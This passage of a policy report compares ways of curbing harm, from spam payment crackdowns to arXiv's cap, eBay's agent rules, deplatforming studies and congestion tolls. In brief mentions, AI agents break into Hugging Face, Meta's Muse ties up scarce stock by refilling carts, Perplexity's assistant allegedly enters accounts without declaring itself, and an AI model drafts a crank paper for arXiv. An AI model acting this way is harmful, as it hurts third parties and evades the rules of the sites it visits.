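|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to leave their banks, but they did not make medicine sales more likely to stop. Most of the programmes found another bank, although they probably lost money and time doing so. Software programmes were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but that figure is based on six accounts out of 16.

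Messages among the sellers provide better evidence that the software campaign worked. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one wrote, using the trade's term for cheap counterfeit software. A week later the same person reported that all the programmes had closed. In fact, at least two survived for a time by removing the complaining manufacturer's products and continuing to sell other brands. The campaign worked because the manufacturer pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that market was larger and more profitable.

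Sellers of medicines also tried to keep investigators from making test purchases. Some telephoned new customers, and others asked for a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks drove away real customers too. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed after a programme began asking for photo identification.

Other sellers disguised the payments they received. At the start of the study in 2010, almost 90% of medicine purchases carried the correct code for the type of business. By the last two months, close to 70% carried a false one, such as that of a grocery shop. One software programme took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. This form of evasion is risky because banks quickly close such accounts when they discover them.

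The harm to innocent sellers is less clear. In June 2011 Visa classified all online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in capital. Online pharmacies then found it extremely difficult to open accounts. Lawful pharmacies probably suffered too, but McCoy and colleagues did not measure how much.

### When AI agents send the mail

Spam should remain vulnerable at the payment stage when AI agents write and send it, because the seller still has to collect the money. Requiring senders to solve computational puzzles looks less promising, because spammers with agents as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face could hijack more computers to solve them.

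Agents can also write a different message for each recipient, which may bring more responses but costs more than filling in a template. If generating a message costs one cent and the spammer earns $49 from a sale, about half of Storm's average order, the spammer needs one sale per 4,900 messages to break even. That rate is more than 2,500 times that of Storm's pharmacy. At that price, such spam would be profitable only if the agents were far more persuasive or chose their targets much better, though cheaper models would lower the break-even rate.

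Mail from honest operators may be harder to control. Suppose 300 people each have an agent send one polite, relevant question to the same scientist. Reading them takes five hours at a minute each. Every message is authenticated, no sender has done anything wrong, and there is no seller whose bank account an investigator could close.

Here the senders would at least bear the cost of a puzzle themselves, since honest operators pay for their own computing. But ten seconds on a machine that costs $1 a day comes to about a hundredth of a cent, which would not deter anyone who wanted an answer. The scientist would probably need a much higher price or a limit on messages from strangers, like arXiv's cap on how many papers each person may submit.

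## arXiv's submission cap and eBay's ban on unattended buying agents

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before other experts have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is real research and belongs in its subject category. AI has made papers much faster to write, but people still have to check them. The online marketplace eBay restricts AI agents that shop for its users. Both platforms limit honest users along with the rest, though eBay's motives are harder to judge.

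### Two papers a month

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from October 1 each person could submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month, across all subjects. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. Now nobody knows what a normal rate is. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and works out better rules.

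According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the cap supplements a limit of three active submissions at a time that has been in force since 2024. Without the older limit, someone could submit two papers on October 31 and two more the next day.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors" for sending many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work by days or weeks (quoted in Gault (2026)). The biologist Prachee Avasthi objects that if a small group is causing the trouble, arXiv should act against them (Avasthi (2026)). But arXiv is short of moderators' time, and moderators have to look at a paper to know that it is poor, whereas software can count a person's submissions with almost none of their time.

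### Why a cap per person need not reduce the total

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This can happen even if everyone obeys the cap. Suppose that 1,000 people want to submit papers in a given month.

| People | Papers each wants to submit | Total without a cap | Total with a cap of two |
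|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 40 |
| **1,000** | | **1,160** | **1,100** |

The cap affects only 20 people and reduces the total by about 5%. If the number of submitters then grows by 6% to 1,060, with the same mix of habits, the total rises to 1,166 papers, more than before the cap. The cap would allow these people to submit up to 2,120.

New submitters are easy to find. Data & Society, a research institute, describes a conversation between arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, and his son about how people outside research hear of the site. The son asked an AI model how to publicise a new theory of the universe, and it produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and step-by-step instructions for submitting to arXiv.

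The October figure is still weak evidence that the cap failed. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years. October's total was 4.4% above September's, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, and one month is too short to tell whether it worked.

The total number of papers may also be the wrong measure. In the example, the cap removes 60% of the heaviest submitters' papers. If each of their papers takes a moderator 20 minutes and every other paper takes five, the moderators' work falls by about 16%, about three times the percentage fall in papers. arXiv could test this by publishing how long ordinary authors wait and how much moderation time the most prolific submitters use.

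A limit on total submissions would protect moderators if the number of submitters grew, but arXiv would then have to choose which papers to refuse. If it accepted the first 1,100 papers each month, people with automated tools could fill the places before others had a chance to submit. If it held a lottery, people could improve their chances by entering more papers. Either way, arXiv would probably need a cap per person as well.

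### Who bears the cost

The cap counts each paper only against the person who submits it. telescoper (2026), a blog on astronomy and academic life, predicts that large collaborations will get around the cap by having different members submit. The rules allow this, and according to Avasthi, arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. A team of six can therefore submit 12 papers a month. Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can rotate its submitters in the same way.

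arXiv could close this gap by counting every paper against all its authors, but that would create new innocent victims. A student whose only paper had a prolific co-author might be unable to post it because the co-author had already used up the allowance.

The current cap is hardest on people who work alone. Avasthi mentions students posting thesis chapters, laboratories that finish three papers at once, and anyone facing a conference deadline. A laboratory can usually find a second submitter, but the sole author of three papers has to hold one back until the next month.

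Rejected papers count towards the cap because moderators have spent time on them. If a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, its author also loses one of that month's two places. Papers that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them do not count. Avasthi fears that this will encourage authors to censor themselves. It could also let someone submit a doubtful paper, withdraw it when a moderator raises questions, and try another without using up a place.

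Avasthi would prefer to give faster treatment to papers that come with their data, code and a record of how the authors used AI, and to have machines check whether the statistics and figures match the data. A fraudster would have to invent this material, most of which honest researchers already have. These measures would help against fabricated studies but much less against trivial ones, because an agent can run a real but pointless analysis and attach a complete and accurate record of it.

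### Banning authors who did not check

arXiv also acts against individuals. Since May 2026, it has threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI model wrote. Examples that 404 Media reports include references to papers that do not exist, and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, authors face an additional requirement before they can submit again.

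The high standard of proof should keep wrongful bans rare, although a co-author who trusted a colleague to check the references might still be banned. It also makes the ban catch carelessness more than low quality, because someone who submits a worthless paper can avoid a ban by checking the references. Research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

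In January, arXiv had begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. The requirement makes a banned account harder to replace, much as a deposit would. It also makes the cap harder to evade, because a paper mill needs an endorsement for each new submitter. However, it makes submitting harder for honest newcomers without contacts in their field.

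In late 2025, arXiv also stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. Moderators no longer have to judge those papers themselves, but authors of good ones have to wait for a journal or conference to review them.

### eBay's rule on orders and its block on browsing

eBay's user agreement forbids "buy-for-me agents" and bots running on language models from placing orders without human review. eBay does not have to show that a particular agent caused harm. The requirement adds friction, because an agent could prepare a hundred orders in a minute but a person would have to look at each one.

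In October 2026, the news site The Verge found that Meta's agent Muse could keep an item on hold at The RealReal, which sells secondhand designer goods, by repeatedly adding it to a user's shopping cart. When a shop has only one of an item, this prevents everyone else from buying it. A few thousand agents doing the same could make much of the stock unavailable without buying anything. The RealReal updated its defences against bots after the report.

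In November, eBay was blocking some agents that were not buying anything. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a user who had relied on Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale before the agent lost access to the site. eBay said that it had not imposed a blanket ban and permitted some browsing with agents, but that it blocked unauthorised copying of its data, including for training AI models. It did not explain why Muse had lost access. Compiling a list of watches does not break the rule on orders, so this user seems to have been affected by a restriction aimed at other conduct.

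The block on browsing was also incomplete. When The Verge tried other searches, Muse sometimes directed users to outside websites that copied eBay's listings. A ban on unattended orders should be harder to avoid, since the order still has to go through eBay. But eBay may find it hard to tell whether a person reviewed an order or an agent placed it without review.

### Protecting the marketplace or the business

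Amazon blocks outside agents from both browsing and buying, while the retailer Target lets them browse in some cases. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has opened a catalogue of a billion listings so that shoppers' agents can buy from it.

Critics suspect that the bans mainly protect the platforms' own business, since an outside agent can compare prices on rival sites and skip the advertisements and recommendations that a person would see. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* describes a pattern in which a monopolist sees that people like a kind of automation, labels it "unauthorized" and gets a court order against it.

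eBay's statements give this suspicion some support. The company is adding AI to its own site and is discussing outside agents with possible partners, so the restrictions could strengthen its position in those talks. However, a platform can have a commercial motive for a rule that also prevents harm. A fair test would be whether eBay's own agents, and those of its partners, also need human review for every order. Shopify's openness may be just as self-interested, since it benefits when its shops sell more, wherever the buyer comes from.

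arXiv's cap raises less suspicion because arXiv does not sell a competing way to publish papers.

### Who visits a website when an agent does

Amazon has also gone to court to stop outside agents. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law, both of which concern access to a computer without permission.

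In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. The court held that customers could not authorise Perplexity to enter their accounts if Amazon objected. On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, cancelled that order and sent the case back to the district court.

The appeals court instead began by asking whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and concluded that it probably had not. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. The court treated the assistant as a tool that helps the customer, so it considered the customer to be the one accessing Amazon. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, stressed that the federal law is aimed mainly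 at hacking, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*.

This makes it easier to connect an agent's visit to a person. A shopping agent works inside a customer's account, which usually lists a name, a delivery address and a payment card, so Amazon can find the responsible customer far more easily than a mail provider can find a spammer.

But the ruling also makes it harder to correct many agents at once. Suppose 10,000 customers use the same assistant, and each customer's use costs a website 50 cents in extra work. If the developer were responsible, the website could bring one claim for $5,000, and one change to the software could end the problem. The website has 10,000 claims worth 50 cents each if only the customers are responsible. It could close their accounts, but then it would lose their business.

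Websites may therefore rely more on system-level rules. The ruling does not require them to admit agents, and Amazon was still blocking outside agents in November. But technical blocks work best against agents that identify themselves. An agent that acts through a customer's own browser can look much like the customer, so a strict block may put honest developers at a disadvantage to those who conceal what their agents are.

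Ropes & Gray's *Tool or intruder* (2026) notes that the court ruled on the facts presented and decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. A court might reach a different conclusion about an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts the website from there. Deciding who accessed a website also doesn't settle who must pay for damage. The ruling would be little help to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because no customer had sent those agents.

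arXiv avoids much of this uncertainty with a rule of its own. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however the authors produced them. A marketplace could likewise make account holders responsible for whatever their agents order. That would settle who pays for an unwanted purchase. It would be less useful if thousands of agents bought up a scarce product within seconds, because each customer could truthfully say that they had ordered only one.

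## Removing accounts and limiting spread on social media

A false rumour can reach millions of people on social media even if each person shares it with only a few friends. Platforms can remove the accounts and groups that post the most harmful material, or they can change how far and how fast any message travels. Most of the research covers removals, which outsiders can observe more easily than changes to a platform's software.

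### Reddit's closure of two forums

Reddit consists of forums that its users create and moderate. In the summer of 2015, the company closed several of them under a new policy against harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed fat people and had more than 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000. Reddit didn't ban the forums' members, but everyone who used the forums lost them, whatever they had posted. The measure therefore fell somewhere between changing the rules and finding the culprit.

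*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) followed 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 users of r/CoonTown. It matched each user with someone who had a similar Reddit history and had posted in related forums, but not in the banned one. About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%.

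Those who stayed posted about as often as their matches but used far fewer hateful words. Use of words on a list the researchers had checked by hand fell by 91% among r/fatpeoplehate users and 81% among r/CoonTown users, relative to their matches. Use of words on a longer list compiled by software fell by 82% and 59%, respectively.

Part of this fall was automatic, because these users had lost the forums where they mostly used such words. Former r/fatpeoplehate users at least doubled their activity in 1,201 other forums, and former r/CoonTown users did so in 275. It is more telling that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant rise in hateful words in those forums, among either the newcomers or existing members. However, they built their word lists from posts in the closed forums, so they would have missed any new insults users adopted afterwards.

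Some members immediately opened copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these too, or they died out within weeks. Reddit could keep closing the copies because it knew what it was looking for, unlike OpenAI, which erased its agents' message board without realising it had done so.

Other members moved to a rival site, Voat, where 1,536 accounts had exactly the same usernames as r/fatpeoplehate users. They continued much as before. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful.

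### Removing the leaders of hate groups

Facebook has tried removing a group's leaders while leaving its audience alone. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examines six operations. In each, the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The researchers followed 26,359 people who had recently interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts. Because the date of each operation depended on how long investigators took to gather evidence, the researchers could compare people whose group had just lost its leaders with people whose group still had them.

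After a removal, people saw about a tenth fewer hateful posts per day on average, a drop of nearly half a post from 4.9. The drop remained when Thomas and Wahedi excluded the removed members' posts, so the audience was not simply finding the same material elsewhere on Facebook. People who had seen the most of the leaders' posts viewed and posted more hateful material at first, but within two months they too were viewing and posting less than before. Researchers who studied only this group, and only for a few weeks, would have concluded that the removals had backfired.

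Both researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and could not share the data on individuals. They relied on Facebook's software to decide which posts were hateful, and they couldn't see what people did on other sites. They argue that the most loyal followers would not have become more active on Facebook if they could easily have found their leaders elsewhere. That is plausible, but some may have followed their leaders to other sites while also becoming more active on Facebook.

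Thomas and Wahedi think it helps to remove all the leaders at once, because those who return with new accounts then have trouble finding one another. This may work less well with AI agents that share a model, since any of them could replace a lost organiser, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Twitter's removals after January 6, 2021

Twitter, now X, removed about 70,000 accounts in the days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, using a panel of American users matched to voter records. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, the panel had 599,686 members, of whom Twitter removed 1,361. Those members had posted 24% of the misinformation the panel shared. When a few accounts cause this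 much of the harm, finding the culprits can reduce it a lot even if nobody else changes.

Other users did change their behavior, however. *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024) reports that people who followed at least one removed account had been sharing more links to misinformation than the average panel member, but shared fewer than average after the removals. Many of the worst offenders also left without being banned. The panel included about 650 users who shared QAnon conspiracy material, and about 200 of them remained two weeks later.

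*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that McCabe and colleagues could not reliably measure how much of this was due to the removals. The attack dominated the news that week, and some people might have stopped sharing election rumours anyway.

Two later studies looked at longer periods. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) tracked 1,778 accounts by the political slant of the news sites they linked to. The accounts became more extreme immediately after the removals, then drifted towards the centre over the following year. Similar accounts on Reddit showed neither change. But conservatives were more likely to have stopped using Twitter by April 2022, so it is unclear how much of the drift was due to their leaving.

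The other study is less favourable to removal. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022. In March 2021, Twitter began banning accounts that repeatedly posted false medical claims. The best-known American vaccine sceptics then produced a smaller share of tweets, but each tweet earned about 40% more retweets per follower than expected from earlier trends. Less prominent sceptics became more active. Sceptical accounts' combined share of the tweets in the sample rose from about 25% to about 60% by the end of 2022.

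Vaccines and vaccine mandates arrived during the same period and gave people more to argue about, so sceptics might have gained ground under any policy. The researchers do not claim that the policy caused the rise. Their results are compatible with those of McCabe and colleagues, who studied political misinformation over a few months, because a sudden mass removal may work for a while even if the remaining accounts later fill the gap.

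### Where banned users go

Closing an entire platform can fail in the same way. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, was offline from January 11 to February 25, 2021, after the Capitol attack. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the browsing records of 112,705 people and found that activity on similar sites, such as Gab and Rumble, grew while Parler was offline, and total activity on fringe sites did not fall.

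The people who move may also be the most committed. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied users of Gettr, another alternative to Twitter. Those banned from Twitter posted similar material to those who still used both sites, but the banned users were more likely to stay on Gettr. Buntain and Snegovaya cite studies in which banned users met more radical material on their new sites or became more hostile. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) found that conspiracy communities were especially resilient.

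Banned influencers tend to lose much of their wider audience. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to Online Figures* reports that, a year after 101 influencers were banned, Google searches for them were 64% lower and visits to their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower. Removal therefore seems better at preventing recruitment than at changing people who already belong. If the danger comes from a small group planning violence, moving the group to a site with fewer moderators could make matters worse.

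### Facebook's vaccine policy

In December 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the accounts that repeatedly posted them. *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) compared posts on 216 public pages and 100 public groups with the previous year's trends. Only a page's administrators can post on it, while any member can post in a group.

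| Anti-vaccine content, compared with earlier trends | Posts | Engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 51% lower | 27% lower (plausible range: 72% lower to 90% higher) |
| Groups | 68% lower | 33% higher (plausible range: 5% to 69% higher) |

Facebook clearly reduced the number of posts, but it is unclear whether people engaged less with anti-vaccine content overall. The result for pages is too uncertain to show that the policy failed. The result for groups is more certain, though engagement with pro-vaccine groups also rose slightly, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Vaccines had also just become available, which probably increased interest in arguments against them.

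Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues blame Facebook's design. Pages link to one another, so the followers of a removed page can easily find others like it. Groups often post the same link within seconds of each other, so some copies remain when moderators delete one. The news feed promotes whatever gets the most reactions. Facebook's removals broke up the network of groups and pages that shared links in this way, but new groups soon reconnected the pieces. A simulation matched the data best when the researchers assumed removals had moved the demand for anti-vaccine posts to other pages and groups.

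Some pages that the policy did not target also disappeared while it was in effect. By February 2022, 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages were gone, as were 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages. Facebook may have removed some of them for other reasons.

The researchers want platforms to follow design safety standards, similar to building codes. Their own evidence suggests that people can evade such rules too. In September 2020, Facebook stopped counting angry reactions when it ranked posts. On anti-vaccine pages, angry reactions then became less common and other reactions more common. The researchers suspect people had switched to reactions that still counted. But the change might also have worked as intended, by showing people fewer posts that made them angry.

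The study covers only public pages and groups. Facebook began removing posts and accounts at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp can't easily judge individual messages because encryption lets only the sender and recipients read them. Shahbaz, a research director at the advocacy group Freedom House, told the radio station WCBE that the problem is how a company should respond to a private conversation. WhatsApp chose a system-level rule that limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. The company cut the limit from 256 chats to 20 and then, in January 2019, to five worldwide, as MIT Technology Review's *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation* reports.

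de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the limit with a model of the kind used for epidemics, in which a message spreads from person to person like an infection. They based it on data from WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit considerably delayed the spread of a message, but it could not stop a highly viral one from spreading through public groups.

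To see why, suppose that every chat has 256 people and that one recipient in a thousand forwards the message. With a limit of 20 chats, each forwarder reaches 5,120 people, about five of whom forward it again. With a limit of five, each forwarder reaches 1,280 people and produces 1.28 new forwarders on average. The number of new forwarders passes 1,000 in the fifth round with the limit of 20 and in the 28th with the limit of five, so the lower limit greatly slows the message but doesn't stop it. If people could forward it to only one chat, each forwarder would produce about 0.26 new forwarders on average, and the message would soon die out.

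In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already passed through a chain of at least five people. The company said the number of these messages fell by 70% within weeks, and that an earlier limit of five chats had reduced all forwarding by about 25%. Outsiders cannot check these figures, which also don't distinguish false messages from true ones. The limit applies equally to rumours and to health warnings that should spread quickly.

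The forwarding limit slows the spread of a message but doesn't stop it, because a determined sender can forward the message again to five more chats or copy its text into a new one. Campaigns can also use more phones. Poynter (2019) describes reports that supporters of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil's 2018 election may have used foreign SIM cards to get around WhatsApp's restrictions on spam. The limit works best on ordinary users who forward messages without much thought, and they are probably most of the people in a chain of thousands.

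### Appeals and the design of the system

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators should pay more attention to the choices a platform makes before any single case arises, such as how it designs its rules and detection software. Public arguments about moderation are usually about whether a platform was right to remove a particular post. In her view, this treats moderation decisions too much like court cases, and platforms make far too many of them for individual corrections to be enough.

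Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day and 1% of those removals, or 10,000, are mistakes. If 5% of the people affected appeal and win, appeals correct 500 of these mistakes, whereas software with half the error rate would prevent 5,000. Appeals against removals also do nothing about harmful posts that the platform promotes.

The legal scholar Kate Klonick likes much of the systems approach, but replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that Douek exaggerates how narrow earlier scholarship was. There is also a good case for keeping individual appeals. A lower error rate does not help someone who has already lost an account and the customers who came with it. People who don't know why a platform removed their post cannot tell whether to change their behaviour or contest the decision. Successful appeals also reveal errors that the company might otherwise miss.

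The European Union's Digital Services Act requires both. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user why. Most platforms must also let the user complain, and must not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their design contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content, reduce those risks, and undergo an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

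The European Commission has enforced both parts. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified, that its advertising database was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings required the Commission to judge an individual post.

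Buntain and Snegovaya collected the tweets they studied through a service for researchers that Twitter has since closed. Without such access, outsiders have to rely on companies' own reports of whether the measures in this section work, as they already do with WhatsApp.

### AI accounts and Moltbook

Platforms also have to deal with accounts run by AI. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They found the accounts because some had posted messages in which the model refused a request and identified itself as an AI. Like arXiv's ban, this method only catches careless operators, in this case those who didn't filter out such messages.

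Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum launched in January 2026, is meant only for AI agents. They post, comment and vote there, but most also work elsewhere as assistants or programmers, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Moltbook's homepage advertised more than 2.8 million agents, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active ones. Meta bought the site in March.

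It is uncertain how much of the activity on Moltbook was the agents' own. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, about an exposed database that would have let any human control the agents. Wiz also found that only about 17,000 humans owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of roughly 88 each. Bans and posting limits would therefore have to apply to owners instead of agents.

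Changing what the forum rewards might be more effective. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms on others. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of upvotes. Changing how the site ranks posts could therefore affect most of what agents reward, but none of these studies tested this.

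Removing leaders might achieve less on Moltbook than on Facebook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found little sustained exchange between agents, so there may be few loyal followers to cut off. Another study, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, found that 18.4% of posts contained language that encouraged other agents to act. A limit on sharing would slow the spread of such posts, but an agent with access to its owner's files could still do harm after reading just one. Requiring the owner's approval before an agent acts on something it read on Moltbook would be better protection, though it would also slow down agents following harmless advice.

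## Congestion pricing on roads and for automated web traffic

Removing accounts works best when a few people cause most of the harm. In a traffic jam, every driver may be obeying the law and delaying the others only slightly, so removing any one car makes almost no difference. Economists have long proposed charging for this kind of harm, and several cities have charged drivers for long enough to measure the results. Some websites now try to charge AI programs in a similar way.

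### How large the toll should be

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that people should pay for the costs they impose on others. Suppose that n drivers use a road and each trip takes t(n) minutes, so that together they spend n × t(n) minutes. One more driver raises this total by

t(n) + n × t′(n),

where t′(n) is the time that one more car adds to each trip. The new driver experiences the first part, but everyone else bears the second. If a minute is worth v dollars, drivers will take the whole cost into account when

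toll = v × n × t′(n).

For example, suppose a trip takes 20 minutes on an empty road, plus one minute for every 200 drivers on it. With 4,000 drivers, it takes 40 minutes. One more car adds only 0.3 seconds to each trip, but a total of 20 minutes across all 4,000 drivers. At 50 cents a minute, that delay costs $10.

The right toll is lower than $10, because a toll keeps some drivers away and each remaining car then delays fewer people. If a toll of $8 persuades 800 drivers not to come, the other 3,200 each take 36 minutes. One more car would delay them by 16 minutes in total, and that time is worth exactly $8.

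Drivers who still come save four minutes, worth $2, but pay $8, so each is $6 worse off. If the 800 who stay away lose $3 each on average, drivers as a group lose $21,600 and might understandably object. The city collects $25,600, so the public gains $4,000 overall, but only if the city spends the money well.

In William Vickrey's 1969 model of rush-hour traffic, a toll can eliminate queues without leaving drivers worse off. Suppose 3,000 drivers want to be at work by 9:00 and must cross a bridge that carries 50 cars a minute. Getting them all across takes an hour with or without a toll. Without one, drivers queue for the best times. A toll that changes minute by minute can charge each driver the value of the wait it replaces. The same cars then cross at the same times without a queue, and the revenue is a net gain. Real tolls change far less often, so they capture only part of this benefit.

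### Stockholm's charge, switched on, off and on again

Stockholm provides unusually clear evidence because it introduced its congestion charge twice. During a trial from January 3 to July 31, 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the ring was about 22% lower than a year earlier. When the trial ended, most of the lost traffic returned, but the total stayed 5 to 10% below the 2005 level. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and traffic fell to roughly 18 to 20% below the 2005 level and stayed there for years, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges – 5 years on* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012).

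The city had also added bus services, but these started months before the trial and continued after it, so they cannot explain why traffic fell when the charge began and rose when it ended. Traffic did not fully return to its earlier level, which suggests that some people had formed new habits.

*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) reports that public support for Stockholm's charge rose from 36% before the launch to 66% a year later. In September 2006, a narrow majority of Stockholm's voters chose to keep the charge, but most voters in the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes opposed it. Many of them would have paid the charge without any say over how the city spent the money.

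### Why London's gains faded

London began charging £5 a day to drive in its centre in February 2003. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, measured congestion by driving test cars around the zone and comparing their times with those at night, when the roads were clear. The extra delay fell from 2.3 minutes per kilometre in 2002 to about 1.6 in the first year of charging, but was back to 2.3 by 2007.

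However, about a fifth fewer vehicles were entering the zone than in 2002. Transport for London blamed congestion on a surge in work on water and gas pipes, and on changes that gave more road space and longer signals to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Critics replied that a flat daily fee was badly designed because drivers who had paid it could circulate all day, even at the busiest times, at no extra charge.

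The traffic counts support the first explanation for the period up to 2007, because more cars should have returned if the charge had been weakening. Minicabs are a better explanation for later years, because they were exempt until 2019 and their numbers grew fastest after 2012. London has since raised the charge to £18. Delays might have been much worse without the charge, but London had no second trial like Stockholm's to measure the difference.

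### New York's first year

New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 5, 2025. The full rate applies from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. The overnight rate is $2.25. Two highways along the edge of the island are free.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which collects the toll and spends the proceeds on public transport, estimates that 11% fewer vehicles entered the toll zone between January and October 2025 than would have without the toll. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) bases its estimate of traffic without the toll on counts from one October day in 2022 and another in 2023, adjusted for the season using traffic on bridges and tunnels. For the full year, the MTA's *ICYMI* (2026) reports 27 million fewer vehicles and more than $550 million in net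 revenue.

The best independent study uses speeds recorded by Google Maps. Cook and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, compared New York with a weighted mix of five other American cities. Their first version, which covered two months, found that speeds in the congestion zone rose by 15%. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025), found an 11% increase.

The MTA found that speeds rose by only 4.6% from 2024 to 2025, but they had been falling by about 5% a year since the start of 2022, according to an analysis of taxi and other trip records in Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*. If speeds would have fallen by another 5% without the toll, the MTA's figure implies that the toll raised them by about 10%, which is close to the independent estimate.

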